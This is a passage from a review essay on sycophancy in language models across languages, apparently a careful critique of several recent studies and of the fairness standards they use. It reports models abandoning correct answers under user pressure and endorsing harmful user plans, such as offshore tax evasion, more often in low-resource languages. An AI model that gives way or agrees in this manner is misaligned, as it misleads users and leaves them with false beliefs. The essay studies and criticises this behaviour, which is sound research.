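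Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, studied the role of uncertainty directly, using English-language exam questions in medicine, economics and business. They put each question to a model 50 or 100 times and recorded how its choices spread over the options. Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy of that spread,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is the share of runs in which the model chose option *a*. A model that always picks the same option has an entropy of zero, and one that splits evenly between two options has an entropy of one bit. The team then suggested a new, wrong option and counted how often the model switched to it.

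On questions where a model had picked the same option every time, the seven models switched answers in 10% to 29% of cases on average, depending on the subject. Where their choices had varied, they switched in 30% to 40% of cases across the four subjects. Llama 3.3 70B's switch rate on economics rose from 7% on the first kind of question to 77% on the second, while Olmo 3.1 32B's rate barely changed on most subjects. Uncertainty therefore makes many models easier to sway, but it explains only part of the problem, since all seven also gave way on answers they had repeated every time. A model that is uncertain more often in Hausa than in English would likely give way more in Hausa for that reason alone.

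Rates calculated from the matrix's cell totals give similar evidence. The models changed wrong answers far more often than right ones. On TruthfulQA, Llama changed 79% of its wrong answers and 49% of its right ones, while GPT-5.4 mini changed 64% and 21%. In this respect the models responded to the challenges fairly sensibly, though they still changed too many right answers.

Changing a wrong answer also often leads to the correct one. Pokharel and Agrawal found that 40% to 45% of the cases of uninformed deference ended on the correct answer, and they compare the effect of pressure to a coin flip. But with four options, a random switch from a wrong answer would reach the right one only a third of the time, so the models may have had some partial knowledge. With three options, as in the Mother Teresa question, the chance would be half, and a rate of 40% to 45% would not suggest partial knowledge.

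If a model's answers vary more between runs in one language, some of that random variation will look like deference to the user. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a study of sycophancy in healthcare, uses a score that corrects for this, but Pokharel and Agrawal's rates are uncorrected.

### Does knowing more make a model give way more?

Pokharel and Agrawal report that models tend to give way more in the languages where they are more accurate, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.83 across six languages, but these correlations don't match the accuracies and deference rates in their paper. Recalculating from those figures gives correlations from −0.15 (GPT-5.4 mini on Global-MMLU) to 0.81 (the same model on TruthfulQA). With only six languages, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and none of the recalculated ones does.

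A more careful analysis in the same paper, which estimates how the odds of giving way change with competence, also finds little evidence of a link. Only one of the six estimates, Llama's on TruthfulQA, clearly differs from no effect. High accuracy in a language does not seem to rule out sycophancy, as Qwen's English results show, but whether accuracy makes sycophancy more likely remains open.

Identical overall rates can hide different failures, as the paper claims, but the rates in its example aren't very close. Llama changed 65% of its answers on TruthfulQA, while Qwen changed 52% on Global-MMLU. A better comparison is between Qwen's own results on the two datasets, where it changed 50% of its answers on TruthfulQA and 52% on Global-MMLU. The difference there is modest, with slightly more of the changes starting from wrong answers on TruthfulQA and from right answers on Global-MMLU.

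How often models abandoned correct answers also depended on how the user challenged them. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned 39% to 48% of its correct answers when the user flatly declared them wrong, compared with 13% to 18% under the other three challenges. Llama changed correct answers most often after the emotional appeal. Qwen did so most often after the claimed majority on TruthfulQA and after the emotional appeal on Global-MMLU. In the flat declaration, the user also tells the model to reconsider, whereas in the claimed majority and the expression of doubt, the user only asks whether it is sure. Some of GPT-5.4 mini's changes may therefore reflect instruction-following rather than sycophancy, and a ranking of models could change with the wording of the challenge.

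### Thin training coverage

All six of those languages have plenty of text online. In June 2026, Shah, Singh and colleagues studied a wider range of 38 languages, which they sorted into three groups. Nineteen are high-resource, including Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. Fourteen are low-resource, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The remaining five (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) are "zero-shot", meaning they are almost absent from the examples developers normally use to teach a model to follow instructions.

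The team prepared 150 prompts on each of 33 topics in every language, which comes to about 1.1 million items across 38 languages and six models. In each prompt, a user states an opinion or plan and invites agreement. For example, one user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks the model to agree that taxation is basically theft.

The models wrote no replies. Free text in a language like Lao might be so garbled that nobody could tell agreement from confusion, so the researchers supplied two replies, one agreeing and one refusing or disagreeing, and calculated which of them the model found more likely. The score of a reply *y* to a prompt *x* is its length-normalised log-likelihood,

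*S*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*tᵢ* | *x*, *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁),

where *t*₁ to *t*_N_ are the *N* tokens of the reply. Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next token after reading the prompt and the reply so far. Without the division by *N*, a long reply would score badly merely for being long. The item counts as sycophantic if the agreeing reply has the higher score, however small the margin. If the model gives the tokens of the agreeing reply a typical probability of 0.20 and those of the other reply 0.19, that counts as much as 0.20 against 0.01.

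| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model preferred the agreeing reply more often in the zero-shot languages than in the high-resource ones, with gaps of 11 to 36 percentage points. Four of the six also had clearly higher rates in the low-resource languages. The rate rose by less than a point for Google's Gemma 3 and fell by a point for Sarvam-M, which the Indian company Sarvam AI adapted to Indian languages. Most of the low-resource languages in the study are spoken in India, so these two exceptions fit the idea that training coverage matters.

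### Agreement or a coin toss?

A model that doesn't understand a language would have no basis for choosing between the two replies, so it would score near 50%. Several rates in the table are close to that. If a model disagreed with these users in English but understood no Khmer, its rate would rise from about 25% to about 50%, and the study would count that rise as sycophancy.

If a model handles some prompts in the zero-shot languages as it does in high-resource languages and picks at random on the rest, Llama would have to pick at random on about 43% of the prompts to produce its figures, and Qwen on about 80%. Random choice could therefore explain the whole rise in agreement for these two models and for Gemma. It can't quite explain the rise for the other three, whose rates are five to seven points above 50%.

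The most worrying results are further from chance. Shah and colleagues report that, in languages such as Khmer and Lao, several models preferred the agreeing reply on more than 70% of prompts about safety-critical topics (illegal activities, substance use, revenge and mental health treatment). With 150 prompts per topic and language, random choice would almost never produce 70%, so something other than chance made the models favour the agreeing replies.

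A model may favour the agreeing reply because it repeats the user's wording, rather than because the model is agreeable. In the paper's samples, the agreeing replies repeat much of what the user wrote. The reply to the tax evader repeats the shell companies, the comparison with theft and the "smart people", while the refusal repeats fewer of these words. Language models tend to give high probability to text that has just appeared, and a model can copy strings in Khmer without understanding them. This would push a model that no longer understood the language above 50%. Scoring both replies after an unrelated prompt would show how much the model favours one for its general phrasing, and rewriting them to repeat the user's words equally would control for copying.

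Qwen's gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages is 18 points on neutral topics and 20 on safety-critical ones, and the other models' gaps are also similar across the two kinds of topic. Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training offers no extra protection in the languages it doesn't cover. But a general loss of comprehension would also produce similar gaps, because a model that can't understand a prompt can't tell whether the topic is safety-critical.

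The results are still not reassuring for people who use these models in Khmer, because a model that can't tell a refusal from an endorsement is unsafe whatever the reason. The remedy would be to teach the model Khmer, as training it to flatter less in English would do little.

The groups also differ in how their text was translated. The researchers translated the prompts and replies from English with three machine translation systems, using different systems for different languages. Two volunteers per language then checked the results. They gave the same rating 90% of the time, but that figure would also count cases where both rated a translation as poor. The prompts in Lao may well be clumsier than those in Spanish, and clumsy wording would partly shape the model's responses.

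### The tokenizer argument

Shah and colleagues trace much of the problem to the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces from a limited vocabulary. Its makers usually choose those pieces to suit the languages with the most text, so words in other languages tend to be split into more pieces. The average number of pieces per word is called tokenizer fertility. They argue that high fertility blurs the model's internal representation of the text, so the prompt no longer triggers the refusals the model learned in preference training, and the model agrees instead.

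Fertility and sycophancy rise together across languages in the general-purpose models, most strongly in Mistral and Qwen. Shah and colleagues treat this correlation, along with the exceptions, as causal evidence, but it is weaker than that because a language with high fertility usually also has little pre-training text, few sample replies and hardly any rated ones. Any of these shortages could produce the same correlation even if the tokenizer had no effect.

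The team also defines a word as whatever stands between two spaces, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't put spaces between words. A "word" in these languages may be a phrase or a whole clause, so its fertility will be very high under any tokenizer. These are three of the five zero-shot languages, so part of the correlation may reflect a spelling convention. Thai, Chinese and Japanese also omit spaces between words, though the study classes them as high-resource.

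Their regression doesn't settle the matter either. Adding language family and script to the resource group explains considerably more of the variation between languages (61% rather than 32% for Llama). But the 38 languages use 18 scripts, 13 of which occur in only one language. When a script has only one language, its term in the regression can fit that language's rate exactly, so the share explained would rise even if scripts made no difference.

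Sarvam AI's own report, *Sarvam-M*, contradicts Shah and colleagues, who attribute the Sarvam-M model's low rates of agreement in Indian languages to a tokenizer made for Indian scripts. Those rates were supposed to be the best evidence for the tokenizer explanation. Sarvam AI started from Mistral Small, a model by the French company Mistral, and tried to add Indian-language pieces to its vocabulary. It lists this attempt among its failed experiments because the model lost knowledge that further training didn't restore. The improvement came from fine-tuning, with about a third of the prompts in ten Indian languages, and from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

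Gemma 3 fits the tokenizer argument better. Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* includes a chart showing that Gemma 3 splits words in Indian languages into fewer pieces than Llama 3.1 or Mistral Small 3.1, which Sarvam-M is built on. Yet Sarvam-M had a lower agreement rate in the low-resource languages despite its less efficient tokenizer, at 19.5% compared with Gemma 3's 26.9%. This suggests that training is the main influence, at least in those languages.

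Shah and colleagues class Odia as a zero-shot language, but Sarvam AI included it in the training data. The zero-shot group therefore isn't truly zero-shot for Sarvam-M, and its average of 56.8% may combine a lower rate in Odia with higher rates in the other languages. On the company's own test of everyday requests, scored from 0 to 9, the average for replies in Odia rose from 3.43 with Mistral Small to 7.82 with Sarvam-M. The test measures quality and is weak evidence about agreeableness, but the gain shows how much training can achieve without a new tokenizer.

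The tokenizer could still contribute. Sarvam AI concluded that developers should build efficient tokenizers into a model from the start of pre-training, and its founder, Pratyush Kumar, credits Gemma's tokenizer with making Indian languages easier for the model to learn. Isolating the tokenizer's effect would require training two models on the same text with different tokenizers. It would be easier to compare Sarvam-M with the unmodified Mistral Small, which would hold the tokenizer fixed and show the effect of the extra training.

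### Cultural framing in Hindi

The studies so far compare translated prompts, so they can't show whether people's natural phrasing invites more agreement. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) tried to separate the effect of the language from that of cultural framing. Beacon is an English test in which a model chooses between a principled reply and one that agrees with the user. Sattigeri prepared 50 prompts in three versions: English, a literal Hindi translation, and Hindi that two annotators had edited to be culturally appropriate.

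Qwen 2.5-Coder-7B, a version of Qwen for programming, chose the agreeing reply in 0% of the English prompts, 2% of the literal Hindi translations and 16% of the culturally adapted Hindi prompts. Sattigeri concludes that the Hindi language added 2 points and cultural adaptation 14. Three other models also agreed more often in adapted Hindi than in English, by 12 to 14 points, but they were not tested on the literal translations, so only one model's results separate the effect of language from that of culture.

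The result also rests on very few prompts. The percentages represent 0, 1 and 8 out of 50, and the 95% confidence interval for the cultural effect runs from 4 to 26 points. The effect would probably still be significant in a paired test, with a *p*-value between 0.02 and 0.04. The largest gaps were in requests for advice, 20 points for Qwen and 25 for Mistral, but these come from four and five prompts.

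A bigger difficulty is that Sattigeri's adapted prompts mostly changed the wording. A culturally adapted prompt is normally rewritten for a local setting, with different people, customs or institutions, but Sattigeri's examples were already about India or about general matters such as antibiotics. Some adapted versions became more formal, a few became more colloquial, and one was identical to the literal translation.

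The most common change in the published examples replaces *mujhe lagta hai*, roughly "it seems to me", with the firmer *mera manna hai*, "it is my belief". In all four examples with this change in the user's claim, the English original had "I believe". The literal translation made the user sound less certain than in English, and the adapted version restored the certainty. If the other prompts follow the same pattern, the adapted Hindi is more faithful to the English in this respect, and some of the 14 points Sattigeri attributes to culture would belong to the difference between English and Hindi.

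Some items don't test sycophancy. In one, the user correctly thinks that India has 28 states, and the supposedly sycophantic reply gives the same number. Another item treats hockey as India's national sport, although India has never officially declared one. When the result depends on eight replies, two or three faulty items could change it noticeably.

The reported checks on the data don't remove these doubts. The paper gives a rate of human agreement for each model, meant to show how clearly the two replies differ. For every model, this rate and the sycophancy rate add up to exactly 100%, so it appears to be the same measurement subtracted from 100%. Llama's Hindi rate of 21.7% is impossible with 50 prompts, and the counts by category give 20%. The effect runs in the same direction in all four models, which is some evidence for it, but the split between language and culture is best treated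 as a hypothesis.

### Register and authority

The Hindi result, if real, may be an effect of register, the level of formality and sophistication in someone's language. Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi (2026) studied this more directly in *Sounding vs. Being an Expert*, comparing explicit authority, where users state their credentials, with implicit authority, where users merely sound educated. They used part of TruthfulQA to test models with downloadable weights in English and in regional variants of Spanish and Portuguese. Some models deferred more to a sophisticated tone than to stated expertise.

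A model that treats formal prose as a sign of truth would correct a schoolchild and defer to a lawyer who made the same mistake, which is unfair even within one language. It could also agree more in some languages than in others, because the ordinary polite way to write to a stranger is more formal in some languages.

Maraia and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between regional variants of the same language. These differences are hard to attribute to the tokenizer, because two variants of Spanish, for example, share their script and most of their vocabulary. The researchers take them as support for the idea that models learn a community's social norms along with its language. That is plausible, but one variant may simply have much more training text than another, or the models may react to small changes of wording that have no social meaning.

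At the same time, each model family was easily swayed on particular subjects, and this pattern persisted across languages. The two findings are compatible if the variant affects how often a model gives way, while the model's training determines which subjects it is easily swayed on.

Other researchers disagree about whether authority matters. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a model agrees because the user has stated an opinion, and that claimed expertise makes hardly any difference. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that deference rises with the rank of the person cited, and offers two reasons for the conflict. First, the earlier study described users by skill level, such as being able to work independently on common tasks, while the later one used recognised roles, such as a board-certified physician. Second, users in the earlier study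 described their own expertise, which a model might reasonably discount because anyone can claim to be a professor. The later study attributed the opinion to a third person.

These details matter in every comparison between languages, because a translator has to choose a level of formality that English leaves open. In Pokharel and Agrawal's challenges, the French and Russian versions address the model formally, with *vous* and *vy*, while the Spanish version uses the familiar *tú*. Qwen yielded more in French and Russian than in Spanish. But it yielded least in Japanese, where the challenges are also polite, so formality alone doesn't explain its results. The emotional appeal also lost some force in Japanese. The user writes there that reconsidering would be a great help, while in the English version the user writes that it "means a lot to me".

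### Where the findings conflict

Studies disagree mainly over whether models agree more or less in the languages they know least. Shah and colleagues found that all six of their models agreed more in the zero-shot languages. Pokharel and Agrawal found that Qwen gave way least in Japanese, its weakest language. The results differ partly because the studies covered different ranges of languages. All six of Pokharel and Agrawal's languages belong to Shah and colleagues' high-resource group, so a model might give way less in Japanese than in English, but more in Lao than in Japanese.

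The tests also measure different behavior. A model does well on Shah and colleagues' test if it prefers a prepared refusal to a prepared endorsement, and on the other if it chooses an answer and keeps it when the user objects. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama agreed less than Qwen in all three of Shah and colleagues' groups, but in the other study it abandoned more correct answers under pressure, on average.

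Preference training could affect these two abilities in opposite directions, because it teaches a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to accommodate the user. If most of that training is in English and carries over imperfectly, both effects would be weaker in other languages. The model would refuse less, which Shah and colleagues would record as more sycophancy, and yield less to objections, which Pokharel and Agrawal would record as less sycophancy. This is speculative, and Qwen's results in Chinese count against it. Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops Qwen, presumably had plenty of Chinese preference data, yet the model abandoned only 22% of its correct answers in Chinese on TruthfulQA.

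A simpler possible explanation for Qwen's firmness in Japanese is that it makes little use of the user's second message and so repeats its first answer. If so, it should also keep its wrong Japanese answers. Comparing the two bottom cells of the matrix for Japanese would test this.

Studies also disagree about the effect of translation. For Qwen, Shah and colleagues found a 16-point gap between high-resource and low-resource languages with translated prompts, but Sattigeri found that literal translation into Hindi added only 2 points. The two used different versions of Qwen. Sattigeri also used a bilingual translator and tested only Hindi, whereas Shah and colleagues used machine translation and averaged results across 14 languages. Hindi may be a favourable case, since in Shah and colleagues' regression its script, Devanagari, was associated with lower rates.

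None of the proposed causes clearly explains the higher agreement that Aldahlawi and colleagues found in Arabic. Shah and colleagues class Arabic as high-resource, so a lack of training data isn't an obvious reason. Aldahlawi and colleagues used prompts translated from English, so naturally deferential Arabic phrasing is an unlikely reason too. Pokharel and Agrawal's matrix could show whether models know less in Arabic or only defer more, but Arabic isn't among their six languages.

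## When a difference in agreement is unfair

A gap in agreement can be unfair even if nobody intended it or has found its cause. It can also be harmless, for example if a model agrees more often in Arabic because the people who wrote to it in Arabic had sounder plans. Whether a gap is unfair depends on what a provider owes to people who use its model in different languages.

Most research on algorithmic fairness concerns the people a system judges, such as loan or job applicants. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) calls this third-person fairness and contrasts it with first-person fairness, which is fairness towards the user. Unequal agreement is a question of first-person fairness. A provider could aim for a model that treats all users identically, serves them equally well, or shows them equal respect, but these aims can conflict.

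### Identical behaviour

Researchers can test for identical behaviour by changing one fact about the user and checking whether the reply changes. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI replayed the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations under first names associated with different genders and races. The names did not significantly affect the accuracy or clarity of the replies. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of reply pairs overall, but more often when users asked for a story.

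The equivalent test for language is to send translations of one message. This is less controlled than changing only a name, because a translation changes every word. The literal Hindi prompts in Sattigeri's study, for example, made some users sound less certain than they did in English.

Identical replies can also be wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that compulsory military service in the United States applies only to men, so a model that gives men and women the same answer misinforms one group. They found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models rewarded treating groups alike. Their own benchmarks include both questions whose answers should differ between groups and questions whose answers should not, and measure whether a model distinguishes between groups only where it should. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*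 (2026) suggests that models may fail such questions because they answer an easier question instead, not because they are unable to recognize the differences.

Suppose a user in Austria and a user in France each write that their country's voting age is 16. The model should agree with the Austrian user and correct the French one, so agreeing equally with both would be a mistake.

Recommendations are a harder case. *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as advisers scoring universities, cities and travel destinations out of 10 in six languages. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 points in English and 10 in Chinese. The team also measured how much higher each country's average score was in its own language than across all the languages. For GPT-4, the difference was 0.52 points for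 China, 0.33 for South Korea and 0.27 for Germany, but only 0.01 for the United States and −0.03 for the United Kingdom. These models date from 2024, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

This isn't sycophancy, because the user in the prompt expresses no opinion. It isn't clearly unfair either, because the prompt doesn't say where the student lives, and someone who writes in Chinese may well get more out of a degree taught in Chinese. But GPT-3.5 also played down Tsinghua's disadvantages in its Chinese reply. Applicants need to know about those whatever language they write in, so the Chinese reply was less useful regardless of the right score.

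### Equal quality of service

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, describes quality-of-service harms, which occur when a system works disproportionately badly for particular social groups. In one example, speech recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. People in the worse-served group benefit less from the system, feel it was not made for them, or do extra work, such as changing how they speak.

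By this standard, the reason for a model's agreement doesn't matter. A model may agree with a false claim in Hausa because it doesn't know the answer or because it defers to the user, but the user is left with the same false belief either way. The reason matters later, when the developer chooses a remedy.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) counts a difference in service as a fairness-related harm only when it distributes power, status, resources or opportunities in line with a harmful social hierarchy. More wrong agreement in Khmer than in English would probably qualify. More wrong agreement in English than in Japanese, as Pokharel and Agrawal found for Qwen, would be a defect but hardly a harm of this kind. The condition helps decide which gaps are most urgent, but it seems too narrow for deciding which to measure, since English speakers misled by the model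 are also served worse than Japanese speakers.

Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared 13 model variants on 11 multilingual datasets and found that models with higher overall performance were not necessarily fairer across languages. For example, a provider can raise a model's average score by improving only its performance in English.

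### Equal respect

A system can also wrong people by how it portrays them, which researchers call representational harm. This includes stereotyping a group, or demeaning it by presenting its members as lower in status or less deserving of respect.

Agreement can be demeaning without containing an insult. If a model points out the flaws of business plans in Russian but praises the same plans in Hindi, it treats Hindi speakers as if they can't take criticism or their mistakes aren't worth correcting. Constant correction in one language can be demeaning too, if it implies that the speakers don't know what they are talking about. Such patterns are hard to detect because each reply may look reasonable on its own. Eloundou and colleagues make a similar point about subtle biases based on names, which could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate without any single user noticing.

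The plan to sell meal kits at a loss of €2 each shows how these notions of fairness can give different verdicts. If the model praises the plan in both Hindi and Russian, it behaves identically but gives both users equally bad advice. If it explains the loss in both languages but adds a compliment in Hindi, its behaviour differs while the quality of its advice is the same. Whether the compliment is respectful depends on how Hindi speakers would take it. If the model mentions the loss only in Russian, it is unfair by all of these notions. Equal quality is therefore the best standard for the substance of a reply, and equal respect is a better standard for its manner than identical wording.

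### Why equal agreement rates are not enough

Suppose 100 people speaking each of two languages each make a claim to a model, and more of the claims are correct in language A than in language B.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are right | 80 | 60 |
| The model agrees with them | 76 (95%) | 54 (90%) |
| Users who are wrong | 20 | 40 |
| The model agrees with them | 4 (20%) | 26 (65%) |
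| All agreement | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |

The unwarranted agreement rate is 20% in language A and 65% in language B, but a study that counted agreement alone, as Aldahlawi and colleagues did, would find no gap. The model's agreement is also less reliable in language B, where the user is right 68% of the time when the model agrees (54 of 80), compared with 95% in language A (76 of 80).

The overall rate hides this because it combines three quantities:

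agreement rate = *r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *u*,

where *r* is the share of users who are right, *t* is how often the model agrees with them, and *u* is the unwarranted agreement rate. Language A gives 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80, and language B gives 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.80.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the same flaw in decisions about people. A lender can accept equal shares of two groups while choosing qualified applicants from one and unqualified applicants from the other. The paper notes that this can happen naturally when the lender has little training data about one group. A language model also has little training data in a low-resource language.

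Their alternative, equalised odds, compares only people for whom the true outcome is the same. Applied to agreement, it requires both

*P*(agrees | user right, language A) = *P*(agrees | user right, language B)

and

*P*(agrees | user wrong, language A) = *P*(agrees | user wrong, language B).

The example nearly meets the requirement for users who are right (95% and 90%) but falls far short for users who are wrong (20% and 65%). Hardt and colleagues also offer a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which for loans protects only the people who would repay. Applying it directly to sycophancy would mean comparing only the users who are right, which overlooks the main problem. The comparison between users who are wrong matters most, because agreement misleads them.

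Unequal agreement can also be fair. If the model treated language B as it treats language A, it would agree with 57 of the 60 users who are right and 8 of the 40 who are wrong. Its agreement rate in language B would be 65%, which is 15 points lower than in language A, even though it applied the same standard to everyone.

Even then, some inequality would remain because more of the claims made by speakers of language B are wrong. They would leave with 8 uncorrected errors per 100 claims, compared with 4 for speakers of language A. When the model agreed with them, it would be right 88% of the time, compared with 95% for speakers of language A. No single criterion removes every difference when a model makes mistakes and the groups differ in how often they are right.

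Equalised odds is also weak because a model that agrees with everybody satisfies it, with an agreement rate of 100% in every cell. A provider could close the gap by making the model more sycophantic in language A. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and rejects it in most cases, because it makes the better-served group worse off without helping the other. The unwarranted agreement rate should therefore be low as well as equal.

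The calculation also doesn't account for how difficult the claims are. If the false claims in language B were subtler, for example, part of the 45-point gap would come from the claims rather than from how the model treats the language. Hardt and colleagues prove that tests based only on such counts can't distinguish some situations that people would judge differently.

### An argument that the gap is unfair

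The case against a gap of this kind rests on four premises:

1. The model agrees wrongly more often in one language than in another.
2. Wrong agreement harms the user.
3. The people who speak the language cannot see the gap or easily avoid it.
4. The provider could reduce it.

The conclusion also requires the moral assumption that it is unfair to leave people with a hidden and avoidable disadvantage because of their language unless there is a good reason. Most people would probably accept this but disagree about what counts as a good reason. Whether discrimination law forbids such a gap is a separate question.

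Some models wrongly agree more often in one language than in another, but the speakers who lose out are not always those of smaller languages. In Pokharel and Agrawal's test on TruthfulQA, Qwen's first answer was correct in 70% of English trials and 60% of Japanese ones. After an objection, it kept only 36% of its correct answers in English, compared with 90% in Japanese. English speakers were therefore more likely to get a correct first answer but less likely to still have one after objecting (25% of all trials, compared with 54% in Japanese). The evidence of a gap is weaker for GPT-5.4 mini and for low-resource languages, so a claim that wrong agreement is more common in one language has to be supported for the particular model and languages.

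**Wrong agreement harms the user.** The evidence includes a practical task as well as the experiments on personal conflicts by Cheng and colleagues. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates repair two faulty machine-learning programs. For one program, each student had help from a chatbot that tended to confirm their ideas, and for the other, from one that tended to correct them. Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one, which was indistinguishable from no improvement. The correcting chatbot also reduced students' confidence in their false beliefs, while the agreeable one had no clear effect on it. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately made the two chatbots very different, so an ordinary gap between languages would probably do less damage.

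The harm also depends on the task. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. This is compatible with the result for the students, whose false beliefs prevented them from fixing their programs, because someone who writes to complain about receiving the wrong headphones may have no false belief for the assistant to confirm. A gap in agreement therefore matters most where acting on a mistake has serious consequences, as it often does in medicine, law and finance.

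**Speakers may not notice the gap.** Most students in the debugging experiment did not notice that one chatbot was excessively agreeable. Cheng and colleagues found that 7% of participants' written reflections on a sycophantic assistant described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for a non-sycophantic one, which was not a significant difference. Few people in either group mentioned objectivity, so this is only modest evidence that users can't tell the two kinds of assistant apart.

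Some users detect sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who compared ChatGPT's replies with those of other models, search results and books, or who posed as someone else to see whether the answer changed. These checks reveal flattery, but not whether a model flatters more in one language than in another. To find that out, a user would have to ask the same question several times in each language and be able to judge the replies.

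People who speak several languages can avoid the gap more easily. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) observed 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento. The Creole is by far the most common main language in Curaçao's homes, but the students mostly used English with a chatbot. When the topic changed from university life to local food and culture, the share of messages in the Creole or Spanish rose from 15% to 24%.

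These students could move to English without much trouble, but many people can't. Even for those who can, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* counts the effort of adapting one's speech to a machine as a harm in itself. Switching to English also may not help. A Qwen user who moved from Japanese to English to get firmer answers would have gotten less firm ones.

**The provider could reduce the gap.** Shah and Singh attribute the small gaps they found in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M to targeted training, which suggests that providers can narrow the gap for the languages they choose to work on.

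Changing a model's instructions can also reduce sycophancy. Naveed and Fain told GPT-5.4 mini to put accuracy before agreement, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA after repeated pressure rose from 60% to 82%. Its general knowledge scores hardly changed. They tested the instruction only in English, so we don't know whether it would work as well in Hausa.

Some ways of doing more are easy, such as translating an instruction, but others are hard, such as collecting good training data in a language with little written text. A provider might reasonably say that it cannot bring every language up to the level of English at once. This excuse is weaker when the provider advertises support for a language, because that invites people to rely on the model in that language.

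### Users may prefer agreement

People can prefer an agreeable assistant without finding its advice more useful, so more agreement is not necessarily a benefit. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 US adults discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants: one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Participants were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

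The three assistants had the same instructions on tone, so this looks like a preference for agreement itself. But the researchers also removed any remaining validating language from the neutral assistant's replies, which may have made it colder. Naveed and Fain's results leave a similar doubt. In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions, and participants found the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The instructions changed both how often and how the assistant disagreed. Naveed and Fain also stress that the participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers, and the more sycophantic versions scored no better than the default one.

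In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots, some participants valued agreeable replies because they lacked comparable support from other people. Others disliked these replies, and one called the chatbot a "yes man". A model can affirm someone's identity without endorsing any false claim, so much of what the first group valued isn't sycophancy, and a fairer model could keep it.

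A short conversation may also be a poor guide to what people would choose if they knew the consequences. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic assistant became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who talked to a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

If speakers of two languages, such as Arabic and English, both like agreement, that doesn't justify a model agreeing more in one of them. Only a difference in their preferences could, and both experiments recruited participants in the United States, so they don't establish one. Even if such a difference existed, it would be an average that many individuals didn't fit. In the experiment with three assistants, 45.4% of participants did not choose the sycophantic one. Letting users choose a style would be better than assigning one by language, although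 Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice would be enough to prevent harm.

### Whether English becomes the standard

Another objection is that talking of a gap treats the model's behaviour in English as normal and its behaviour in every other language as a deviation. This worry has some basis. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that American English has an advantage over British English in training data, tokenizers and generated text, so one variety is the default even within English. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 56% of the datasets, counted once for each language they cover, were translations. They warn that translation from English imports an English-centred framing. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias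 in Multilingual Language Models*, warn that research on bias may concentrate on English-speaking countries' ideas of fairness.

The objection is weak when a claim is false. The unwarranted agreement rate compares the model's replies with the facts, and English can have the highest rate, as it did for Qwen. A low rate in English also does not mean that the English replies are correct.

English still influences which facts researchers test. A set of common misconceptions translated from English mostly contains those that English speakers thought of. A model could correct all of them in Hausa and still confirm a false belief about a local medicine that no English benchmark mentions.

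The objection is strongest for advice and moral judgement, where a translated test still relies on American verdicts. Showing unfairness on such questions requires verdicts from people who know the setting, or a test that doesn't depend on a verdict, such as checking whether the model sides with both parties to the same dispute.

### Bluntness and excessive caution

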